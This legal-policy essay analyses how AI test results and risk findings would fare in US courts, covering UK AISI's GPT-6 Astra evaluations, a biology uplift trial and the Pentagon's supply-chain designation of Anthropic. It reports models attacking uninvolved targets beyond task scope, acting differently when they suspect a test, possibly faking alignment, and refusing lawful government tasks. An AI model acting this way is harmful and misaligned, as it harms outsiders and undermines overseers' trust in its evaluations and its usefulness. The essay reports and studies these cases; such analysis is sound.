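These results would support a finding that GPT-6 Astra, when stuck on a hard hacking task and running without classifiers, may attack people who have nothing to do with the task. An agency with the necessary power could reasonably use that finding to require developers to isolate such tests from the internet. They would not support a finding that the product on sale attacks outsiders in 29% of its work. Souly and colleagues wrote scenarios that were likely to bring out the behaviour, and believe OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of it. However, some runs ended before the model had finished, so it might have attacked more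 often with more time.

In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs. It attacked in 4 of 49 when the testers added one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". An agency that banned the model would have to explain why it had not required clearer instructions instead. It could fairly answer that four attacks after an explicit prohibition are still too many.

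The agency would also have to address contrary evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks recorded 34 serious incidents for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may behave better in everyday work and worse when it can't solve a hacking problem. A finding limited to hacking tasks would therefore be much easier to defend than a finding that Astra disobeys more than its predecessor.

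UK AISI also has evidence from outside simulations, because some agents attacked real targets during its own tests in July. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison thought the attacks were unsurprising, since UK AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers. These objections affect who deserves the blame and how often such attacks would happen elsewhere, but the agents still took harmful action outside a simulation, which laboratory evidence usually doesn't show. Most of this evidence concerns an Anthropic model, so it would help an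 agency less in a case about GPT-6 Astra.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Officials often infer biological danger from a model's answers to written questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, and assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

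The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to about 2.6 times the internet group's. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, 40.4% in the AI group and 18.8% in the internet group. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

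Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range around that estimate included no benefit.

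The trial would support a finding that AI models from mid-2025 did not enable many beginners to do this work, and it would give a developer a good answer to an agency that treated a high score on written questions as proof of danger. It would not support a claim that AI gives would-be attackers no help, because the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect and did not study experts. It would also prove nothing about a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

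The trial would be too weak to win a developer a licence under a law that required developers to prove safety. An agency that had to prove danger could not cite the AI group's extra progress and leave out the main result. The agency could argue that newer models are better, but it would need to show that they had improved on the problems that held these beginners back, such as the models' frequent mistakes on one of the core tasks.

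### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they work out that they are being tested, as drivers do when they see a police car, so test results may not show how they normally behave. Souly and colleagues call this the main potential limitation of their results. GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its reasoning that parts of its environment might be simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason to attack. Some of the flaws it spotted in the simulation were real, but in one case it decided that a 64-character string was fake because it counted only 63 characters.

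OpenAI could therefore argue that GPT-6 Astra attacked only because it knew that nobody would get hurt. UK AISI answers that the model often attacked while unsure whether the target was real, and sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. The model had also broken its instructions whether or not the target was real. But UK AISI could not rule out that the model's suspicions explained part of the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol.

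Evidence that a model is safe is also weaker if the model recognised the test. Transformer reported concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's alignment tests. A developer that asks a court to disregard a bad result because the model recognised the test will find it harder to rely on its own good results.

A judge is unlikely to require an agency to solve a problem researchers have not solved. The agency would be in a strong position if it reported how often the model mentioned a test and whether the model behaved differently in those cases. If the agency copied the 29.2% figure into its decision but left out the limitation the testers considered most important, the developer would have a good argument that the decision was arbitrary.

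### Repeating a test and trusting its source

Another laboratory may not get the same result from the same test. A model's answers vary from run to run, developers update and withdraw models, and in UK AISI's tests other AI models simulated the outside world and graded the results. Fifty runs of ten scenarios also provide less evidence than one run each of fifty scenarios, much as a single group of rats was too little evidence to support the formaldehyde ban. AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability, so a low score may only mean that the tester stopped early.

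The APA does not require an agency to repeat its experiments. But if a developer repeats a test before the decision and submits a different result, the agency has to respond. The agency can protect itself by recording the exact model version, the settings, the scoring instructions and the full transcripts. UK AISI published five randomly chosen examples of the starting conditions in its Astra test, which lets outsiders judge the fairness of the scenarios but not of the grading.

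Governments have good reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train its model on published questions and raise its score without making it more capable or safer. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. UK AISI itself disclosed the set-up mistake in Zero Energy, which a developer could not have spotted from the score. An agency could reduce this problem by releasing sample tasks and having another body check the rest. UK AISI and CAISI have already worked together on an assessment of Kimi K3.

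Agencies also depend on what developers tell them. An unfavourable result that a company publishes about its own model is strong evidence, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability, and it would struggle to argue in court that an agency was unreasonable to believe that conclusion. But OpenAI defined "critical" for its own safety policy, so the agency would still have to show how that level relates to the wording of a statute.

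Favourable results need more checking, even when they come from an outside body. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its post. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. METR said the review had not changed any of its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency can still use such work if it acknowledges the arrangement and looks for confirmation elsewhere. For instance, it could check OpenAI's claims about Astra's cyber skills against Irregular's tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported an average success rate of 59% on a set of long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

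### Acting before the proof is complete

Supporters of early action argue that an agency that always waits for a conclusive study will have conclusive evidence only about old models. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. UK AISI also stressed that its results show only the minimum that the models can do. Haigh urged organisations to strengthen their defences even though he thought the test proved less than some people might assume.

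Opponents can reply that Haigh was giving advice, which a company can weigh against its own circumstances, while an order takes away that choice. A mistaken order does harm too, because security teams also use capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Under *State Farm*, uncertainty alone cannot justify an order, and incomplete tests can be wrong in either direction, as METR's three figures show.

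The reply is convincing against a permanent ban but much weaker against a short, limited restriction. If it had the power, an agency with only the Zero Energy results could bar unsupervised use of GPT-6.2 Astra on sensitive government networks for three months and retest the model with its safeguards on and security staff watching. UK AISI already plans a new version of Zero Energy in which models start from outside the network as well as inside it. If GPT-6.2 Astra could not get in from outside, the agency would have a reason to lift the restriction, and OpenAI would have a strong case in court if the agency refused.

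## The right to answer, secret evidence and free speech

A government test can contain a mistake that only the developer would notice, such as a wrong setting or a faulty scoring rule. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution may entitle the developer to see the evidence and answer it before the agency decides. The amendment forbids the federal government from taking away liberty or property without "due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. The right can apply even if the statute behind a decision does not mention notice. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what officials can make a developer write about a model's dangers and what they can do to the model because of what it expresses.

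### What a company must stand to lose

Due process applies only if the government has taken away something the Constitution protects. Property is the simplest example. In 2012 the Ralls Corporation, a Chinese-owned American company, bought four small companies that planned wind farms in and around airspace used by the US Navy in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that checks foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies, and nobody showed Ralls the evidence.

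In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had property rights in the companies it had bought. The government therefore had to tell Ralls about the planned decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The statute stopped judges from reviewing the President's security judgement, but the court could still examine whether the procedure was fair. A developer ordered to withdraw its model could make a similar argument.

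Damage to reputation alone does not entitle someone to a hearing. The Supreme Court held this in *Paul v. Davis* (1976), ruling against a man whose photograph the police had put on a flyer of "active shoplifters". Five years earlier, the Court had ruled for a woman whose local police chief posted her name in liquor shops. That notice also made it illegal to sell her alcohol, so she lost a legal right as well as her reputation. Lawyers call this combination "stigma-plus". A critical report from CAISI would probably fail the test because it takes away no legal right, which is also why it usually isn't final agency action.

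The D.C. Circuit accepts two kinds of "plus": automatic exclusion from some category of public contracts, or a stigma so severe that it largely shuts the company out of its trade. In August 2026 the court decided two cases about the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies within four days of each other, and the outcomes differed because the companies chose different arguments.

DJI, a drone maker, argued only that the stigma shut it out of its trade. It had lost one of its largest American contractors and another major client, and several states had barred their agencies from using its drones. But DJI still led the market, with 90% of global consumer sales according to testimony cited by Judge Garcia. He contrasted it with a dairy company that sold almost everything it made to the government and was effectively put out of business by a finding of dishonesty. DJI lost its due-process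 claim, though it won on other grounds. A large AI developer with millions of private customers would have the same difficulty showing that it had been shut out of its trade.

Hesai, a Chinese company that makes light-based sensors for cars, successfully relied on its automatic exclusion from contracts. It didn't have to name a contract it wanted, because losing the right to be considered was enough.

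Some foreign developers may not have even this protection. In a 2002 case about groups the State Department linked to the Real IRA, the D.C. Circuit held that foreign organisations without property or a presence in the United States had no due-process rights. The government could make the same argument against a Chinese company that posts model weights online but has no American office or assets.

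### Notice before the decision

The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024, and the company sued that May. During the case, officials told the judge they had new information. In October they withdrew the listing and immediately made a new one, with additional reasons and evidence. Hesai saw this material only afterwards. The trial judge upheld the listing, but the D.C. Circuit reversed on August 18, 2026 in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026).

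The court took its rules from cases about foreign terrorist organisations. Once officials have reached a tentative decision, they must warn the company, give it the unclassified material they plan to use and let it reply, at least in writing. The Pentagon objected that companies given advance notice might move assets or conceal who owned them to hide their links to the Chinese state. Garcia answered that officials need a specific reason to postpone notice, not just a general appeal to national security. Hesai was a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it.

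In a real emergency, officials can sometimes act without warning. The Supreme Court once let them seize a yacht this way because the owner could have sailed it away. The government could cite that case against a developer that is about to publish a dangerous model's weights, since a warning might lead the developer to publish early and nobody can recall the copies. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off later.

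The Pentagon also argued that its mistake was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that might have changed the decision. The trial judge agreed, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument because Hesai could not tailor a reply to evidence it had never seen, and the new listing differed in important respects from the old one. When an agency has completely failed to follow a required procedure, the court will not excuse the failure if there is any uncertainty about whether it mattered. An agency that showed a developer nearly all its evidence and accidentally left out one minor document would have a better argument that its mistake was harmless.

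The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, has been more willing to excuse such mistakes. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), it found that officials had denied a charity a fair chance to answer terrorism allegations, but it excused the error because it was confident that a better procedure would not have changed the outcome. A developer that can choose where to sue therefore has a reason to consider Washington, D.C. However, the California judge in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* found that Anthropic, too, was entitled to be heard before the government acted.

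Hesai remains on the list while the Pentagon gives it a chance to respond, which it should have had earlier. The Pentagon had already published a new list in June that also names Hesai, and the court suspected that officials had repeated the mistake.

### Classified evidence

The right to see evidence normally does not cover classified material. The government can show that material to the judge alone, and in 2024 Congress expressly allowed this for the Pentagon's list. When Garcia sent DJI's case back, he left the trial judge free to decide whether DJI or its lawyers should get some form of access to the secret reasons.

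Courts can reduce the unfairness of secret evidence. In *Al Haramain*, the Ninth Circuit said officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. These measures might be easier with some AI companies than with a foreign charity. Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, although a clearance does not entitle anyone to see a particular file.

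The government has reasons for secrecy besides stopping developers from training on the questions. Questions about weapons could help an attacker, and officials' reasons for suspecting a model might identify an informant. But a judge who reads the file without the developer's help may miss technical errors. Suppose a classified test has 60 tasks involving power-station software, and a model is recorded as completing 41. If the scoring program also counts every simulator crash as a success, the real score might be much lower. The developer's engineers might spot that quickly if they could see the scoring rule. A summary giving the model version, tools and scoring rule could reveal such errors without revealing the tasks.

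### Levels of scrutiny

When a law restricts speech or makes someone speak, how closely a court examines it depends on the kind of speech and the reason for the law.

| Level | Typical use | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic rules that do not regulate speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to it |
| *Zauderer* review | Duties to disclose plain facts about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a proper aim, without undue burden |
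| Intermediate scrutiny | Most limits on commercial speech, and rules that affect speech regardless of its content | An important aim, and a law that serves it without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules that depend on the topic or viewpoint of non-commercial speech | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

*Zauderer* review is named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and lawyers still argue over how far it extends beyond advertising.

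The level of scrutiny often decides the case because lawyers can nearly always imagine a less restrictive law. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that stopped employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. Employers could still punish workers for skipping a meeting about safety equipment. Because the law depended on the meeting's topic, the court applied strict scrutiny. California argued that workers at such meetings were a captive audience. The court answered that neither the Ninth Circuit nor the Supreme Court had ever used that idea to justify limits on what private speakers say, and on October 29 it kept the law blocked.

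Laws can survive strict scrutiny, particularly in national security cases. The Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) and still upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful activities.

### The TikTok ruling

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would effectively ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted protected speech. The government defended the law as a way to protect the data of about 170 million American users and to prevent China from secretly manipulating what they saw. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the data protection rationale was unrelated to the content of speech on the app. It did not rely on the manipulation rationale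 because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone.

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force the company to hand over Americans' data. The Court said the government did not have to wait for that to happen before acting. It found it reasonable to predict that China could use the data to track federal employees, collect material for blackmail and spy on companies. The justices gave substantial deference to lawmakers' inferences because lawmakers often have to act before the evidence is complete.

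The government had also filed classified evidence in the lower court. The Supreme Court based its decision only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately to praise that choice, because the other side has no chance to answer secret evidence. The government won on public evidence and judicial deference, so the case does not show that secret evidence can justify restricting speech.

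The ruling would help the government most against a chatbot that sends Americans' conversations to servers in China, and much less against a Chinese open-weight model that an American company runs on its own computers, because the data can stay on those computers. The ruling also concerned a judgement Congress made after years of official negotiations with TikTok. An agency acting on a short memo could cite the same deference, but it would still have to satisfy the APA.

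### Whether a model is speech

No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs or weights. A mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a trial judge in Florida was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were speech. The judge let the company argue that its users have a right to receive them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on the case.

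Developers would rely on older cases about computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export controls that stopped him from posting encryption source code online. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects such code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied only intermediate scrutiny because the order was aimed at what the program did.

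Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can't read ideas in billions of numbers. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights to share their work, and that an order against publishing them restricts that exchange. With outputs, it is unclear whether a person is speaking at all. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Barrett similarly asked whether a company is expressing itself when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts count as hateful.

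Even if courts protect both, the agency's reason for a restriction will matter. An order that limits a model because it can break into computer networks resembles the order in the DVD case. A ban on private use of a model because it repeats Chinese Communist Party narratives, as CAISI found DeepSeek's models did, would target ideas. A court that treated the model's outputs as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny to that ban. An agency's order would be more likely to survive if it relied on the security results and left out the propaganda results.

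### Compelled risk reports

The First Amendment also restricts laws that make companies speak. This affects risk findings because agencies often depend on what developers report about their own models, so a company forced to describe a danger may be providing the government's evidence of it.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept part of a California child-safety law on hold. The law required online businesses to write a report on each new service that children were likely to use, describing how it might expose them to harmful content and how the business would reduce that risk. Businesses had to give the reports to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish them. The court applied strict scrutiny because the state was making companies give opinions on which content harms children and act on those opinions. The court said California could instead have encouraged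 companies to offer content filters or enforced its existing criminal laws.

The same court drew a finer distinction on November 9, 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. One law, SB 253, makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue publish their greenhouse-gas emissions. The other, SB 261, would make companies with more than $500 million publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

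The judges allowed California to demand figures for a company's own emissions and for the energy it buys. They treated these figures as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that the figures would inform investors and help to cut emissions. They applied strict scrutiny to figures for suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those concern other people's conduct. California gave the same two reasons for this requirement, but they weren't enough, and not only because the scrutiny was stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would often have had to rely on estimates, and that the state had no evidence linking these disclosures to lower emissions.

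The climate-risk reports also failed strict scrutiny. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, then say how climate change should affect their plans. The court saw these as subjective judgements on a politically contested subject, and thought California could encourage voluntary reports instead.

The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the vote was two to one. Judge Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253 because he did not think that being potentially useful to investors is enough to make information commercial speech. The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still has to decide whether the requirement on suppliers and customers can be separated from the rest of SB 253.

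### The AB 2013 appeal

The next ruling could come in a case about AI itself. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an illustrator might learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

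The company argues that the law forces it to speak, discriminates against its viewpoint, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, applying intermediate scrutiny to the free-speech claim. On appeal, the company wants strict scrutiny. California and a coalition of civil society groups want rational-basis review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

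The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by November 28.

The reasoning will matter more than the result for laws that require safety reports, such as California's SB 53:

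- If the court upholds AB 2013 under a lenient test, states will find it easier to defend duties to report safety incidents or publish test results. Developers could still argue that a forecast of catastrophe is a different kind of speech.
- If it upholds the law under intermediate scrutiny, factual duties will probably survive, but states will need evidence that each one serves an important purpose. Developers would have a better basis for suing, and a court could suspend a duty while it examined that evidence.
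- If xAI wins on vagueness or trade secrets, AB 2013 could fall with little effect on safety laws. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.
- If the court applies strict scrutiny to a bare summary of training data, nearly every AI disclosure law in its territory would be open to attack, including the incident-reporting duties in SB 53.

Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Neither state is in the Ninth Circuit, so their federal courts could disagree with the ruling, though developers there would certainly cite it. Transformer interviewed two supporters of California's law, and both expected the state to win.

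### Safety facts and risk opinions

The states argue that safety disclosure is ordinary commercial regulation. Drug companies have to list side effects, and public companies have to describe the main risks to their business, even though much of that is prediction. An AI developer knows far more about its model than any customer does. The number of times a model helped testers plan an attack is as factual as the amount of salt in a tin of soup, even if the developer finds it uncomfortable. Some free-speech advocates agree. The Knight Institute, which defends First Amendment rights, argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

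States can also distinguish SB 53 from the climate-risk law. SB 53 requires a safety framework, but the developer writes it and chooses its thresholds and methods. A company that describes how it already tests its models is reporting a fact about itself.

Developers argue that a risk opinion is not a neutral fact. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimating the likelihood of one means choosing among disputed theories about what future models and criminals will do. A company whose engineers think such fears are science fiction would still have to discuss them in the state's terms, because SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" and requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of it. The public could then read the compelled summary as an admission. A very similar argument defeated California's climate-risk reports, and the politics of AI risk are at least as contested.

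The states' arguments are more convincing for events and measurements, and the developers' are more convincing for forecasts. A report of when a model escaped its test environment and which systems it reached resembles a company's own emissions figures. A statement that the next model has an "acceptable" chance of causing mass casualties resembles a climate-risk report. Test scores are closer to facts, though a developer could object if the state dictated a disputed scoring rule and made the company present the result as a measure of danger.

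A legislature worried about court challenges could require developers to report incidents, test methods and results, but not their overall judgement about danger. That requirement would be easier to defend, but officials would then have to interpret the results themselves.

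## Two courts on the Pentagon's risk finding against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put most of these questions before two courts at once. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes on the same day. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

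American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with looser terms than those of the commercial product. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

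In autumn 2025, while negotiating a wider deployment of Claude, Pentagon officials insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

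On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### From two social media posts to two designations

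At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar a caterer at an army base from also catering at Anthropic's offices.

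The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael produced on March 2, the next business day. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, claimed an approval role in operations, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

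On March 3 Hegseth signed designations under Section 3252, a defence procurement law, and Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic received notice of both the next day and sued in both courts on March 9. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the FASCSA determination itself until March 19.

### What the two statutes say

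Congress passed the law that became Section 3252 after a 2010 Senate report warned that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. FASCSA followed in 2018 and applies to more agencies and products. Their definitions of supply-chain risk look alike but differ in a few important words:

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
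| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product or system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
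| Where a supplier sues | A federal trial court, under the APA | The D.C. Circuit, under 41 U.S.C. § 1327 |

FASCSA sets its own standard of review in 41 U.S.C. § 1327. The court must set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary or capricious, violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's statutory power, violates a required procedure, or lacks substantial support in the administrative record as a whole, including any classified material the government submits. These grounds closely follow the APA tests that Judge Lin applied, and the substantial support requirement is, if anything, stricter as written than arbitrary-and-capricious review. An easier test therefore doesn't explain the government's win in Washington.

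### Final action

Judge Lin had to decide whether Hegseth's post was a final agency action. The government argued that he could not have meant the ban on doing business with Anthropic literally, because he had no power to impose it. She answered that the head of the department had announced a decision, made it effective immediately and called it final. The Pentagon could also enforce it quietly by not renewing a contractor's work. If an agency could avoid review by pointing out that it had no power to act, courts could never stop it from exceeding its powers. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, so Anthropic won that claim.

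She was less certain about the part of the post that directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. She called its finality "a close call" and did not decide the question, because the formal designation was unlawful anyway.

Anthropic also sued civilian agencies that had followed the President's order. The government called their decisions "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin rejected that description for eight agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, because they had ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products and so ruled themselves out as customers. Anthropic lost its APA claim against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because they had only taken steps toward ending that use. Anthropic also failed to show that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

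In Washington, Anthropic did not need to rely on the APA because FASCSA lets a supplier petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being told that an agency has excluded it, as the legal publication Lawfare explained. This difference comes entirely from the statutes. Section 3252, by contrast, restricts court review when the government limits what it discloses about a decision, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways to avoid this restriction. The government filed its whole record publicly in California, so it had little basis for relying on secrecy.

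### "An adversary" and "any person"

Michael's memorandum argued that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" over the military, which met the definition in Section 3252. Judge Lin held that the definition covers hidden acts such as sabotage and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary of the United States. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

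In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The National Law Review (2026) reports that they found Anthropic had manipulated, in the ordinary sense of the word, Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, a supplier's motives don't matter.

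Katsas accepted that Section 3252 suggests hostile intent and that Judge Lin had reasonably found none, but he thought FASCSA did not require it. The two courts therefore do not contradict each other on this point. The definition is the clearest example of the courts differing because the statutes differ, and it was probably the most important factor in the two decisions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. Under that rule, a stadium's ban on "knives, guns and other objects" would not cover scarves. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", coming after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", covers only deceptive or subversive manipulation. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful contract terms that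 officials disliked.

The majority's best argument is that Congress had Section 3252 as a model when it wrote FASCSA, yet wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But the dissent is right about how broadly the majority's reading could apply. The National Law Review points out that a software company could become a supply-chain risk because it can cut off a customer that hasn't paid or send out updates.

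The same reasoning could cover ordinary AI safety training. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent, and this also controls how the model operates. The main remaining limits on FASCSA are that an official must find that excluding the model is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available.

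### The government's evidence

The Pentagon can make its case without claiming that Anthropic is disloyal. Nobody can predict how a frontier model will behave in every situation by inspecting its weights, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Training affects what a model will refuse to do, and Anthropic, which openly objects to some lawful military uses, could train those objections into a later version. A commander might then discover during a battle that Claude refuses a lawful task.

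Officials could also cite incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael said that at a meeting that December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

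The judges in the majority took this argument seriously. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". In September the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it couldn't do national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. *不服判决*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported this finding, citing Bloomberg.

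Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic answered the most alarming claim by saying that once it delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The model doesn't change on its own either. Each new version is a separate model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before anyone uses it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

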